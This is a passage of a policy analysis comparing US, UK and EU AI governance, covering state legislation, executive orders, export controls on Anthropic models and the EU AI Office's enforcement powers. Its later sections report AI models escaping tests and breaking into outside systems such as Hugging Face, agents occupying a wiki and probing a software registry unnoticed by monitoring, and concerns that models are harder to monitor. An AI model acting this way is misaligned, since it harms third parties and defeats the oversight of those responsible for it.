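Several comparisons of all 50 states provide only weak evidence that party control explains AI legislation. Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, collected 181 AI bills from 2018 to 2022, of which states enacted 27. They estimated how a state's chance of adopting an AI law varied with its politics, its economy and what neighbouring states did. States under full Democratic control were more likely to adopt one, but the result was significant only at the 10% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a link this strong up to one time in ten. The governor's party, the legislature's average ideology and the state's vote for Donald Trump made no significant difference. High unemployment and inflation were associated with fewer laws.

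The model has about 15 explanatory variables for at most 27 enactments, so the estimates cannot be very reliable. It also includes a measure of Democratic control but not of Republican control, and therefore cannot show whether AI laws pass more easily because one party holds every office or because that party is the Democrats.

The same researchers found a clearer party difference in how individual legislators voted. Democrats and liberals were more likely to support bills that protect consumers from AI, while votes on economic development bills showed no such divide. Party may therefore affect the content of AI laws more than whether a state passes any.

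Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, analyzed 385 bills by looking for combinations of traits shared by the states that introduced many bills, instead of estimating each trait's effect separately. One combination was a Democratic-leaning electorate and a young population, and another was high income and a Democratic governor. California, New York and Illinois fit both, but so do Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, which have no frontier law.

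By late June 2025, New York had introduced the most AI bills that year but Texas had passed the most, according to Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI*. A follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), found that bills often failed to pass in rich states with Democratic-leaning voters. The researchers suspect that technology companies there persuade legislators to stall, but they did not measure lobbying. Bills also stalled in some states with a Democratic governor and a Republican-leaning legislature, as veto player theory would suggest, but this was the weakest of the four patterns they found.

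The best evidence that institutions matter comes from Kim's Georgia Tech doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, which studied more than 600 state bills from 2017 to 2025. A bill was significantly more likely to pass if its sponsor was politically aligned with both the legislature and the governor. Bills with more co-sponsors were also more likely to pass. This is close to a direct test of vetoes, because it compares sponsors who are aligned with those who can block a bill and sponsors who aren't. But well-placed sponsors may choose bills that would have passed anyway.

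Researchers disagree about how the content of bills differs by party. Kim found that Democratic sponsors concentrate on oversight and risk, and Republican sponsors on school curricula, safety and online content. But UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle* reports that Democratic states focus on funding and economic development, while Republican and divided states focus on product safety. Kim sorted bills by their sponsor's party and UC Davis sorted them by which party controls the state, which may explain some of the difference. The categories are also vague enough that two careful researchers could classify the same bill differently.

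### A Democratic Congress and a Republican president

In November 2026 the Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress, and they will take control in January. They will then decide which bills get a hearing and a vote, and their committee chairs will be able to demand documents and testimony from AI companies and federal agencies. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026) expect the result to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, but think it could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight.

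Oversight is a safer prediction than legislation because it doesn't need the president's cooperation. To pass a law, Democrats will still need Republican votes to end debate in the Senate and President Trump's signature. They could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that would help them little on AI while the president can veto their bills.

The midterms have a more certain effect on preemption. Until January, Republicans control the agenda and can try to attach a ban on state AI laws to a must-pass bill. After that they will need the agreement of Democratic leaders, whose party governs the three states with the most to lose from a ban. This explains why Representative Trahan, who in July sponsored a bill that would have overridden the state laws, could ask two weeks after the election for "floor preemption", which would let states set stricter rules than the federal ones.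 It is one of the clearest examples of an election changing the content of a proposal.

Trump and the Democrats could still strike a bargain, because he wants to stop the states from regulating AI, many Democrats want federal duties on developers, and neither side can get what it wants alone. But Trump wants a light standard, and a federal law that lets Illinois keep stricter rules would give AI companies little relief. Divided government will probably leave the content of American AI law to the states for at least two more years.

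### Why a large majority produced no British bill

Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful models, won 411 seats and introduced no bill. Under the British system, nobody could make it keep the promise. More than 80 Labour MPs would have to vote against their own government to defeat it, and they can rarely force a vote on a bill that ministers have not introduced. Labour backbenchers can win when they care enough, as in July 2025, when they made ministers drop much of a welfare bill, but no comparable rebellion has formed over AI.

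The Liberal Democrats won a slightly larger share of the vote in 2024 than Germany's FDP did in 2021, but the electoral system left them with less power. The FDP got a ministry and a say in how Germany voted on the AI Act, while the Liberal Democrats went into opposition with no power over the government's plans. Under proportional representation, Labour would have needed partners with about a sixth of the seats, and those partners could have demanded an AI bill in return for their support. They could equally have demanded that Labour not pass one, as the FDP might have. Coalitions give more parties influence over the rules but do not necessarily make the rules stricter.

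The electoral system does not explain why ministers lost interest in the bill. They were worried about economic growth and Washington. They also made the bill more controversial by considering adding copyright to it, which would have drawn in musicians, publishers and technology companies. Waiting carried little political risk, since few people base their vote on AI.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, when Labour replaced its leader without a general election. This is close to a natural experiment, because the prime minister changed while the parties' strength in Parliament stayed the same. If British AI rules depend on what the prime minister wants, Burnham should be able to change them quickly.

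So far Burnham has changed the priorities more than the rules. Cavanaugh and Singer describe a programme of regional investment and decentralisation, in a country where London has 80% of the operational data centre capacity. Burnham promoted Kanishka Narayan, who remained minister for AI, and expanded the business department to include science and innovation. Four months later he spoke more urgently about losing control of AI than Keir Starmer had, and proposed the Manchester Compact. But the government still has not announced a bill on frontier developers. This suggests that replacing the main veto player does not change the law if the new one also prefers to wait, although less than five months is a short time to judge by.

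### Where the AI companies are

A simpler explanation is that governments protect their own companies. This fits well with the position of France and Germany in November 2023, when they wanted to spare their promising developers strict rules. It also fits the US government's reluctance to restrain the companies that lead the world in AI.

California fits this explanation poorly. It has 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, by Lee-Makiyama and Lozano's count, but was the first state to pass a frontier AI law. Living near the companies seems to create both supporters and opponents of regulation. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, represented San Francisco in the state senate, and several of SB 1047's best-known critics represented the same city or Silicon Valley in Congress.

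Britain does not fit the idea that governments regulate lightly to protect their own AI companies either. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but it belongs to an American company, and nearly all the other leading developers are foreign. A government concerned only with protecting its own industry would have had little reason to hold back. British ministers may be trying to attract foreign companies, but if wanting AI companies leads to light rules just as having them does, the explanation fits almost any country that has no AI law.

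### Pressure from Washington

British ministers reportedly delayed their AI bill in early 2025 to align with the new Trump administration. That February, Vice President JD Vance warned a summit in Paris against excessive regulation of AI, and the United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit's declaration. Britain gave its own reasons, including that the declaration did not address national security enough. American pressure is a plausible explanation for the delay, but it cannot explain the whole British approach, because Rishi Sunak's government chose not to legislate in 2023, when President Biden was preparing to impose reporting duties on developers.

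The pressure on Brussels was more public. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and three months later the Commission proposed the Omnibus. According to the University of Turku post, Washington sees European over-regulation as a challenge to American technological leadership.

Delays to the standards for high-risk systems explain the Omnibus's changes to the AI Act better than American pressure does. American companies had the most to gain from weaker duties on general-purpose models, but the Omnibus left those duties on schedule. It postponed the rules on high-risk systems, which cover thousands of European companies, and the standards for those rules were already late before Trump returned to office. American pressure may still have made Europeans more willing to reopen the Act.

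### Lobbying and public opinion

Lobbying is hard to separate from institutions, because institutions determine whom a company has to persuade. The opponents of SB 1047 needed to persuade only the governor. In Europe, a developer that had lost the argument in Parliament could turn to its national government, as Mistral and Aleph Alpha did. In Britain, a company that wants no law has to persuade only a few ministers to leave the bill off the timetable. Any system with many vetoes therefore helps lobbyists who want to stop a law, while those who want to change one do better where few people decide.

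Opponents of AI rules do not always win. Companies opposed several of the duties that Illinois adopted, and the EU kept binding rules for foundation models although three large governments opposed them. The University of Turku post cites research finding that technology companies have held back federal action in the United States, but the companies have not persuaded Congress to override the state laws.

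Public opinion explains the differences poorly. Polls in both the United States and Britain regularly find majorities in favour of stricter AI rules, yet neither Congress nor Parliament has passed a general AI law. Voters can favour stricter rules without caring enough to change their vote. AI was rarely a headline issue in the 2026 midterm campaign, as Klaassen, Klonick and Smith note, so the Democrats' victory is weak evidence of what people think of frontier models. It will still affect AI law, because it changed who can block a bill.

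### Why three cases are not enough

Tsebelis's warning about comparing Britain with the United States also applies here. There are more possible causes than cases, so several explanations will always fit. The cases also influence one another, so they are not independent evidence. Britain delayed its bill partly because of American politics, and New York copied California.

The 50 states offer a much better comparison, because they share a federal constitution, a language and the same AI companies. Thirty-six states elected governors in November 2026, and some will switch between divided and one-party control in January. Researchers could follow the same kind of bill in those states before and after the change. They could also compare states where a party narrowly won the last office it needed for full control with states where it narrowly lost it, since luck decides many close elections.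 Including states under full Republican control would show whether having one party in control matters more than which party it is.

Researchers can learn little from the states about the effects of electoral systems or the number of chambers, since nearly all states elect legislators by first past the post and only Nebraska has a single chamber. They will also have to account for legislative resources. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Innovation in the US States* argues that legislatures with more staff, longer sessions and better pay can write more complex laws, which fits California and New York well. Parinandi and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind, but few of the laws in their data were as complex as SB 53.

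The 27 EU countries vary more in their coalitions. They must all apply the same AI Act, so researchers cannot compare its content across countries, but they can compare how each government uses the choices the Act leaves to it. If coalitions cause delay, countries with more governing parties should have taken longer to name their AI authorities, after adjusting for wealth and the quality of the civil service. If coalitions also affect content, those countries should differ from the others in how far they go beyond the Act to protect workers.

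Nearly all EU countries use some form of proportional representation, so testing the effect of first past the post would require looking at democracies outside the EU. Canada, like Britain, uses first past the post. Its government proposed a general AI law in 2022, but the bill lapsed in January 2025. Although that government lacked a majority, it got further with an AI bill than Britain's Labour government has with one.

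## Lasting law or quick executive action

Elections affect how long AI rules last. A new president can cancel a predecessor's executive orders on the first day, whereas a Congress that dislikes a statute has to pass another one. People who want lasting rules argue that companies will not build safety systems around a requirement that may disappear after the next election. Others worry more about a model with capabilities nobody expected. They argue that legislators would need months to respond, so somebody in government must be able to act within days.

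The United States has relied on quick executive action under two presidents with very different views on regulation.

### Biden's order and its revocation

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks but placed few duties directly on companies. The main one was the reporting rule for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to report their safety tests and how they protected a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report their location and computing power.

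The reporting rule was based on a section of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law. That section only lets the president demand information from companies about the industries national defence depends on, so the Commerce Department could not use it to make a company fix a model or delay a release. Critics in Congress and the technology industry thought even the reporting rule stretched the law too far.

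Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, about a year after the reporting duty began. Three days later, in Executive Order 14179, he told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to suspend or undo whatever conflicted with the new aim of American dominance in AI. The GW Regulatory Studies Center sees this rollback as half of a policy that also used Executive Order 14365 to try to stop the states from regulating.

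Some of the voluntary work survived. The Commerce Department kept its AI Safety Institute, renaming it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed in 2024 to give the institute access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not make test results public or cover every frontier developer. But the agreements outlasted the legal duty, probably because the companies found the tests useful and the new administration had little reason to stop them.

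### The June 2026 order

Trump returned to the subject after Anthropic revealed the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. He postponed a signing ceremony in May because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). He signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June.

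*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) sets up a classified benchmark for hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide which systems are "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. For example, a company planning to give a model to selected banks on 1 September could let officials test it from 2 August.

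Section 3 rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models. A later section, standard in executive orders, says that nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. A company that thought officials were imposing a licence anyway would therefore have to sue under some other law.

PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the new framework with Biden's reporting rule. The two are only loosely alike, because Biden's rule was compulsory but required only information, while Trump's framework is formally voluntary but gives officials the model itself. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* calls the benchmark a stronger basis for reviewing models than anything in Biden's order, because it could measure when a model had become dangerous.

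### The export controls on Fable and Mythos

The Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter on 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order and three days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own foreign employees in the United States, access to Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). If the Lyon company had built its CV-ranking tool on Fable, its customers in France would have lost access to it that night.

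The Commerce Department normally publishes new export rules, often after inviting comments. It can also use an "is informed" letter to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence, and the requirement applies immediately. Officials have often used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

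The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied to all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only the answers, not the weights. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. Officials could reply that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers.

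David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has given the government's side. He says a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic (reportedly Amazon) found a way round Fable's safeguards that could help someone make a working cyber weapon. He says officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and, when it refused, used export controls as a last resort. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reason was fear that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere could use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

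Anthropic disputes the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the company wrote that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws that were already known. It added that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find similar flaws without anyone bypassing their safeguards.

In late June the Commerce Department let a small group of American cybersecurity firms use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the letter.

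### Is it a licensing system?

In August, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* by Adam Conner, who leads its technology policy work. Conner conceded that none of the administration's steps amounted to licensing on its own, but argued that together they did. The government decides which models it wants to examine, gets early access to them and helps choose who else gets it. The export controls then showed every developer what could happen to a company that refused a request.

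Conner's main evidence is that on 26 June, two weeks after the letter, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public and openly attributed the change to a government request. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. Others who favour less regulation than Conner does have reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the Foundation for American Innovation, a centre-right think tank, calls the programme an involuntary preapproval regime.

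Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. In *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal website Lawfare, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who has been able to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters particularly to Britain because the White House had interrupted AISI's voluntary access to new models the month before.

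A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve private companies' releases, but two people familiar with the matter said it was deciding who got early access (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). On 29 September the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026).

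Conner is probably right about the pressure on companies, but two cases in one month do not prove that a settled system exists. OpenAI may have agreed partly because it shared the government's concerns, and it waited only 12 days. The best test would be for a developer to decline to take part and release a covered model. If it suffered no retaliation, the framework would look voluntary. Outsiders cannot easily apply this test while the framework is secret, because they do not know which models it covers.

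### Speed against fair procedure

The case for the June letter depends on speed. If Sacks is right about the danger, a two-month hearing would have left the model available to every hostile government while it ran. No American statute gave officials a better tool, since the state frontier laws rely mainly on published frameworks, incident reports and fines. Congress might take years to create one.

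The drawback was that almost nobody could check the decision. The public did not see the letter until Bloomberg published it four days later. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee in July that no other agencies had formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026). The campaign group Protect Democracy is suing for information about the framework (Allen, 2026).

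Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a hacking test could help hackers and would let developers train their models to pass it. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified but publishing a threshold for computing power or capability, so that developers know whether the government will want to review their models.

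Companies also have few rights of appeal. The 2018 export control law exempts the Commerce Department from the usual court review of agency decisions, so companies can sue mainly on the grounds that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may leave the court with little to decide. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the letter lifting the controls included no criteria for imposing them again and no guarantee of notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers had even less protection, because the government negotiated only with Anthropic.

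The evidence on equal treatment is worse for the administration. It reportedly had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities. It had also been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models. When such a decision is made, outsiders cannot tell whether it is a security measure or a punishment, and even officials acting in good faith would find it hard to prove their motives. The request to OpenAI two weeks later suggests that Anthropic was not the only target, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

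A procedure can be both fast and fair. American federal judges can issue an emergency order without hearing the other side, but the order normally expires after 14 days, and the judge must hold a hearing before replacing it with a longer one. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional suspensions would work similarly. An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy website, proposes a new agency that would have to prove its case with independently validated findings, and whose orders would lapse if it missed its deadlines.

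Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The obstacles to such a law are the Senate's 60-vote rule and a president who may prefer the freedom he has now. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that some people in the industry have begun to miss Biden-style regulation. Their view makes some sense, because Biden's order could not have taken a model away from its customers.

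### How the EU adjusts its law

The EU has three main ways to update its rules for general-purpose models without passing a new law. All three are slower than a Commerce Department letter, but their results are public and apply to every developer in the same position.

The first is the code of practice. Independent experts chosen by the AI Office began work in September 2024 and published three drafts for comment by developers, academics, campaigners and national officials. The final version appeared in July 2025, about two months late. The Commission and the member states then assessed whether it was adequate. The AI Office can arrange a revision as technology and standards develop. A revision could include better tests of AI agents, for example, but could not create a duty that the Act does not contain. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, must still obey the Act and show compliance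 in another way.

The Commission writes guidelines, usually after a public consultation, to explain how it interprets the Act. Its July 2025 guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video, with some exceptions. Guidelines do not bind courts, and the Court of Justice can overrule the Commission's interpretation. But companies usually follow them because the Commission enforces the rules for these models. The Commission can therefore decide in practice who has duties without a vote by any elected body, which makes guidelines the EU tool most like executive action.

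The Commission can change parts of the law itself through a delegated act. It consults national experts, adopts the text and sends it to Parliament and the Council, which have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. Either a majority of all members of Parliament or a qualified majority in the Council can block the act. The Commission can use this power to change the 10²⁵ threshold or to add a use to the high-risk list, if the use falls within a field already on the list, such as employment. It cannot add a new field, ban a practice or raise the fines.

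| Tool | Who has to follow it | Who can stop or cancel it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Agencies, and companies where a statute allows | The next president, Congress by statute, or a court | About three months from Biden's order to the first reports |
| "Is informed" letter | The company that receives it | The Commerce Department, or a court in limited cases | Hours |
| EU code of practice | Nobody, though signatories commit to it | The Commission and member states can find it inadequate | About nine months |
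| EU guidelines | Nobody directly, though they guide the Commission | The Commission, or the Court of Justice | About three months from consultation to publication |
| EU delegated act | Everyone the changed rule covers | Parliament or the Council | Three to six months after the Commission adopts it |

These tools suit gradual change better than emergencies, and the Commission does not always use them promptly. It missed the Act's February 2026 deadline for guidelines on which systems are high-risk, which left companies like the one in Lyon uncertain for longer. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to use a separate power under the Act to order a developer to restrict or withdraw a single dangerous model.

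### Sunset and review clauses

A government can also decide in advance when it will reconsider a rule. Under a sunset clause, a law or power expires on a set date unless lawmakers renew it. A review clause only requires officials to examine the law and report, and the law stays in force whatever they find.

A veto usually keeps existing law in place, but when a law has a sunset clause, anyone who can block its renewal can end it. In March 2020 an American surveillance power dating from the 2001 Patriot Act lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on an extension. A sunset clause in a federal AI law would carry the same risk, and companies might put off expensive safety work if they expected the law to lapse. The risk would be smaller in Britain, because a majority government could renew the law.

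The AI Act relies mostly on reviews. The 2024 text requires the Commission to consider each year whether the bans and the high-risk list need changing, and to evaluate the whole Act by August 2029. The Commission's power to adopt delegated acts lasts five years but renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects, which makes it a very weak sunset clause. California's SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. None of these clauses requires lawmakers to act on the advice. The Omnibus came well before the Act's first full evaluation because a deadline was approaching.

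Sunset clauses therefore seem better suited to emergency orders than to statutes. If an order expires after 45 days, officials have to gather evidence to keep a model off the market for longer, while companies can plan around a statute that has a review clause instead. Lawmakers could still set a long sunset on one uncertain detail, such as a computing threshold, without risking the expiry of the whole law.

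### What evidence would help

Independent researchers with security clearance could help settle the June dispute by trying the reported bypass on Fable 5 as it was on 12 June and comparing the results with what GPT-5.5 could do. If only Fable gave serious help with an attack, quick action probably prevented some harm. If both models gave the same minor help, the government withdrew a product from hundreds of millions of people for little benefit.

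To compare lasting law with quick executive action, researchers would need a record of every time a government restricted a model or decided not to, since one case would not settle the question. The record should show how long officials took in each case, whether later tests confirmed the danger, what users lost because of the decision, and whether similar models received the same treatment. False alarms would count against quick executive powers, and serious attacks during a long legal process would count against slower ones. Governments will probably keep much of this information secret, so an inspector general or a committee of Congress may have to compile it.

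Durability is easier to observe because Biden's reporting duty ended on a known date. Researchers could compare what developers told the government about their safety tests in 2024 and in 2025. If little changed, companies may not need a permanent legal duty to keep sharing this information. If the reports became thinner or stopped, the argument for a statute is stronger. A second comparison will be possible in January 2029, when a new president can cancel Executive Order 14409 in a day but will need Congress to override SB 53.

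## Whether the authorities can check what AI companies do

Even after an authority gains the power to punish companies, it may not notice their violations. Defenders of the British approach think skilled testers with access to new models matter more than the text of a law. They seemed to be right in spring 2026, when AISI got early access to Claude Mythos Preview and the EU did not.

The EU, too, depended on companies' goodwill at that point. On 11 May, Reuters reported that OpenAI had offered the European Commission access to its cybersecurity features, while the Commission had met Anthropic four or five times without yet discussing access. According to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic also turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Anthropic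 has since offered the agency access to Mythos. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU would make sure it got any access it needed once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August.

### The AI Office's powers

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and other information from developers of general-purpose models. A company that ignores one request gets a second, and the Commission can then fine it for not answering (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Refusing a request is punishable in itself, so the Commission doesn't have to prove that the model breaks any other rule (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

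If a developer's answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. For example, if a developer reports that its model refuses to help users break into computer networks, the office could ask for the test results, run its own tests and require better safeguards if the model did help. If it found a serious risk to the EU as a whole, the Commission could make the developer restrict the model or take it off the market. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million.

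The office has also opened separate channels for whistleblowers, the public and companies that build on someone else's model. It has appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The whistleblower channel could be the most useful of these, because a developer's employees often know things that would never appear in its official documents.

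### Powers, staff and access compared

The American and British testing bodies have none of these powers. CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a scientific agency within the Commerce Department that does not regulate companies. It can test a model whose weights are public without permission, as it did with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in 2025, but it needs the developer's agreement to test an unreleased one. A developer could legally refuse, but might hesitate to do so because the Commerce Department also runs the export controls that forced Anthropic to switch off two models in June.

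The three states with frontier AI laws rely mainly on documents to check what companies do. California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, and the state's attorney general can sue for penalties. New York is setting up its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks. In Illinois, private auditors will do much of the checking from 2028.

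| Authority | Legal powers over frontier developers | Staff and budget | Access to models before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office (EU) | Can demand information, evaluate models, and require changes or withdrawal | More than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the safety unit; a 2025 plan added €12 million for expansion | No routine access; lawyers dispute its reach over unreleased models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
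| AISI (UK) | None | More than 100 technical staff; about £66 million a year | Often, with the developer's consent | None |
| CAISI (US) | None | Small team; Congress allowed its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024 | Under voluntary agreements | None |
| California | Receives incident reports; can sue | Existing state agencies | None | $1 million |
| New York (from January 2027) | Will receive incident reports; can seek penalties | New office in an existing department | None | $1 million, then $3 million |
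| Illinois (from January 2027) | Will receive incident reports and summaries of internal risks; yearly audits from 2028 | Existing state agencies; developers hire the auditors | None | $1 million, then $3 million |

The budgets are only roughly comparable, because the British figure covers a year's work, the European one covers only an expansion and the American one was an upper limit. Staff figures for the AI Office vary. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Parliament that the safety unit had over 40, most with technical backgrounds (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). By either count, AISI has more than twice as many technical staff, but it has no power to compel anyone.

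### How governments learned of the summer's incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests. As far as the public record shows, no government discovered any of these intrusions itself. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion into its systems, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI identified itself five days later, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

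Brando Benifei, the AI Act negotiator, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that AI models had hacked real companies. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). But a Commission official said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission of the incidents "bilaterally before they become public" (*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*).

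Both accounts may be accurate, since Benifei sits in Parliament and the companies had no duty to inform its members. The official's answer only partly defends the system, because the Commission learned what the company chose to tell it, whether by private message or by blog post. *After an AI broke into Hugging Face*, by Digital SME, an association of small technology firms, similarly says that almost everything known about the breach comes from the company responsible.

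Two earlier OpenAI incidents are more worrying for regulators because outside researchers had to uncover them. In one, OpenAI agents occupied an inactive German-language wiki for two months and left each other about 18,000 posts. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that neither OpenAI's monitoring nor the AI Office had caught it. In the other, researchers said that agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI says its agents used the site for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest.

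The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach. Regnier confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had also reported the wiki incident, which dated from the spring, but would not say when it had done so. Euractiv wrote eleven days later that OpenAI had not reported the wiki incident, but Regnier's on-the-record statement seems the better evidence. A Commission spokesperson confirmed to Euractiv (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*) that OpenAI did not file a report on the RubyGems incident. The AI Office nevertheless knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

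OpenAI may have had a defensible reason, because the Act leaves some doubt about how bad an incident must be to count as serious. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives developers five days to report a cybersecurity breach and fifteen to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web observes that neither deadline clearly covers agents that do something nobody intended but cause no measurable damage. An authority would probably want to hear about such cases while they are still harmless.

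### What the Commission has asked the companies

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. Virkkunen told Euractiv that they went to only some developers of the most advanced models because the Commission had already been in close contact with the others. The office asked how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release. It also questioned more than 30 companies about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

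The Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second round of information requests in October, directly about the incidents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported the requests on 12 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office had first reviewed documents the companies provided voluntarily and judged them insufficient. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

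This is the best evidence so far that the text of a law matters. The companies had cooperated, but not enough, and the Commission could then require answers, whereas AISI in the same position could only have asked again.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing to open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. The Commission has not announced a model evaluation, a restriction or a fine under these powers.

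### Whether the AI Act covers a test that goes wrong

The AI Act may not cover conduct that the Commission wants to punish. It exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) notes that it is unclear how this rule applies when a model escapes from a test meant to be contained.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face breach. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) concludes that the exemption probably removes the duty to report it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that OpenAI did have to report it, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. The facts support arguments on both sides, because one of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on sale in Europe, but OpenAI said that the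 model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released.

Bastians and Herbosch's reading seems more persuasive for this breach, since it involved a product on the European market. That reading would not cover an incident involving only unreleased models, which is a serious gap. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the Commission relies on that argument, the Court of Justice may eventually have to rule on it. Lawmakers could settle the matter sooner by amending the exemption, and some were already discussing this in September.

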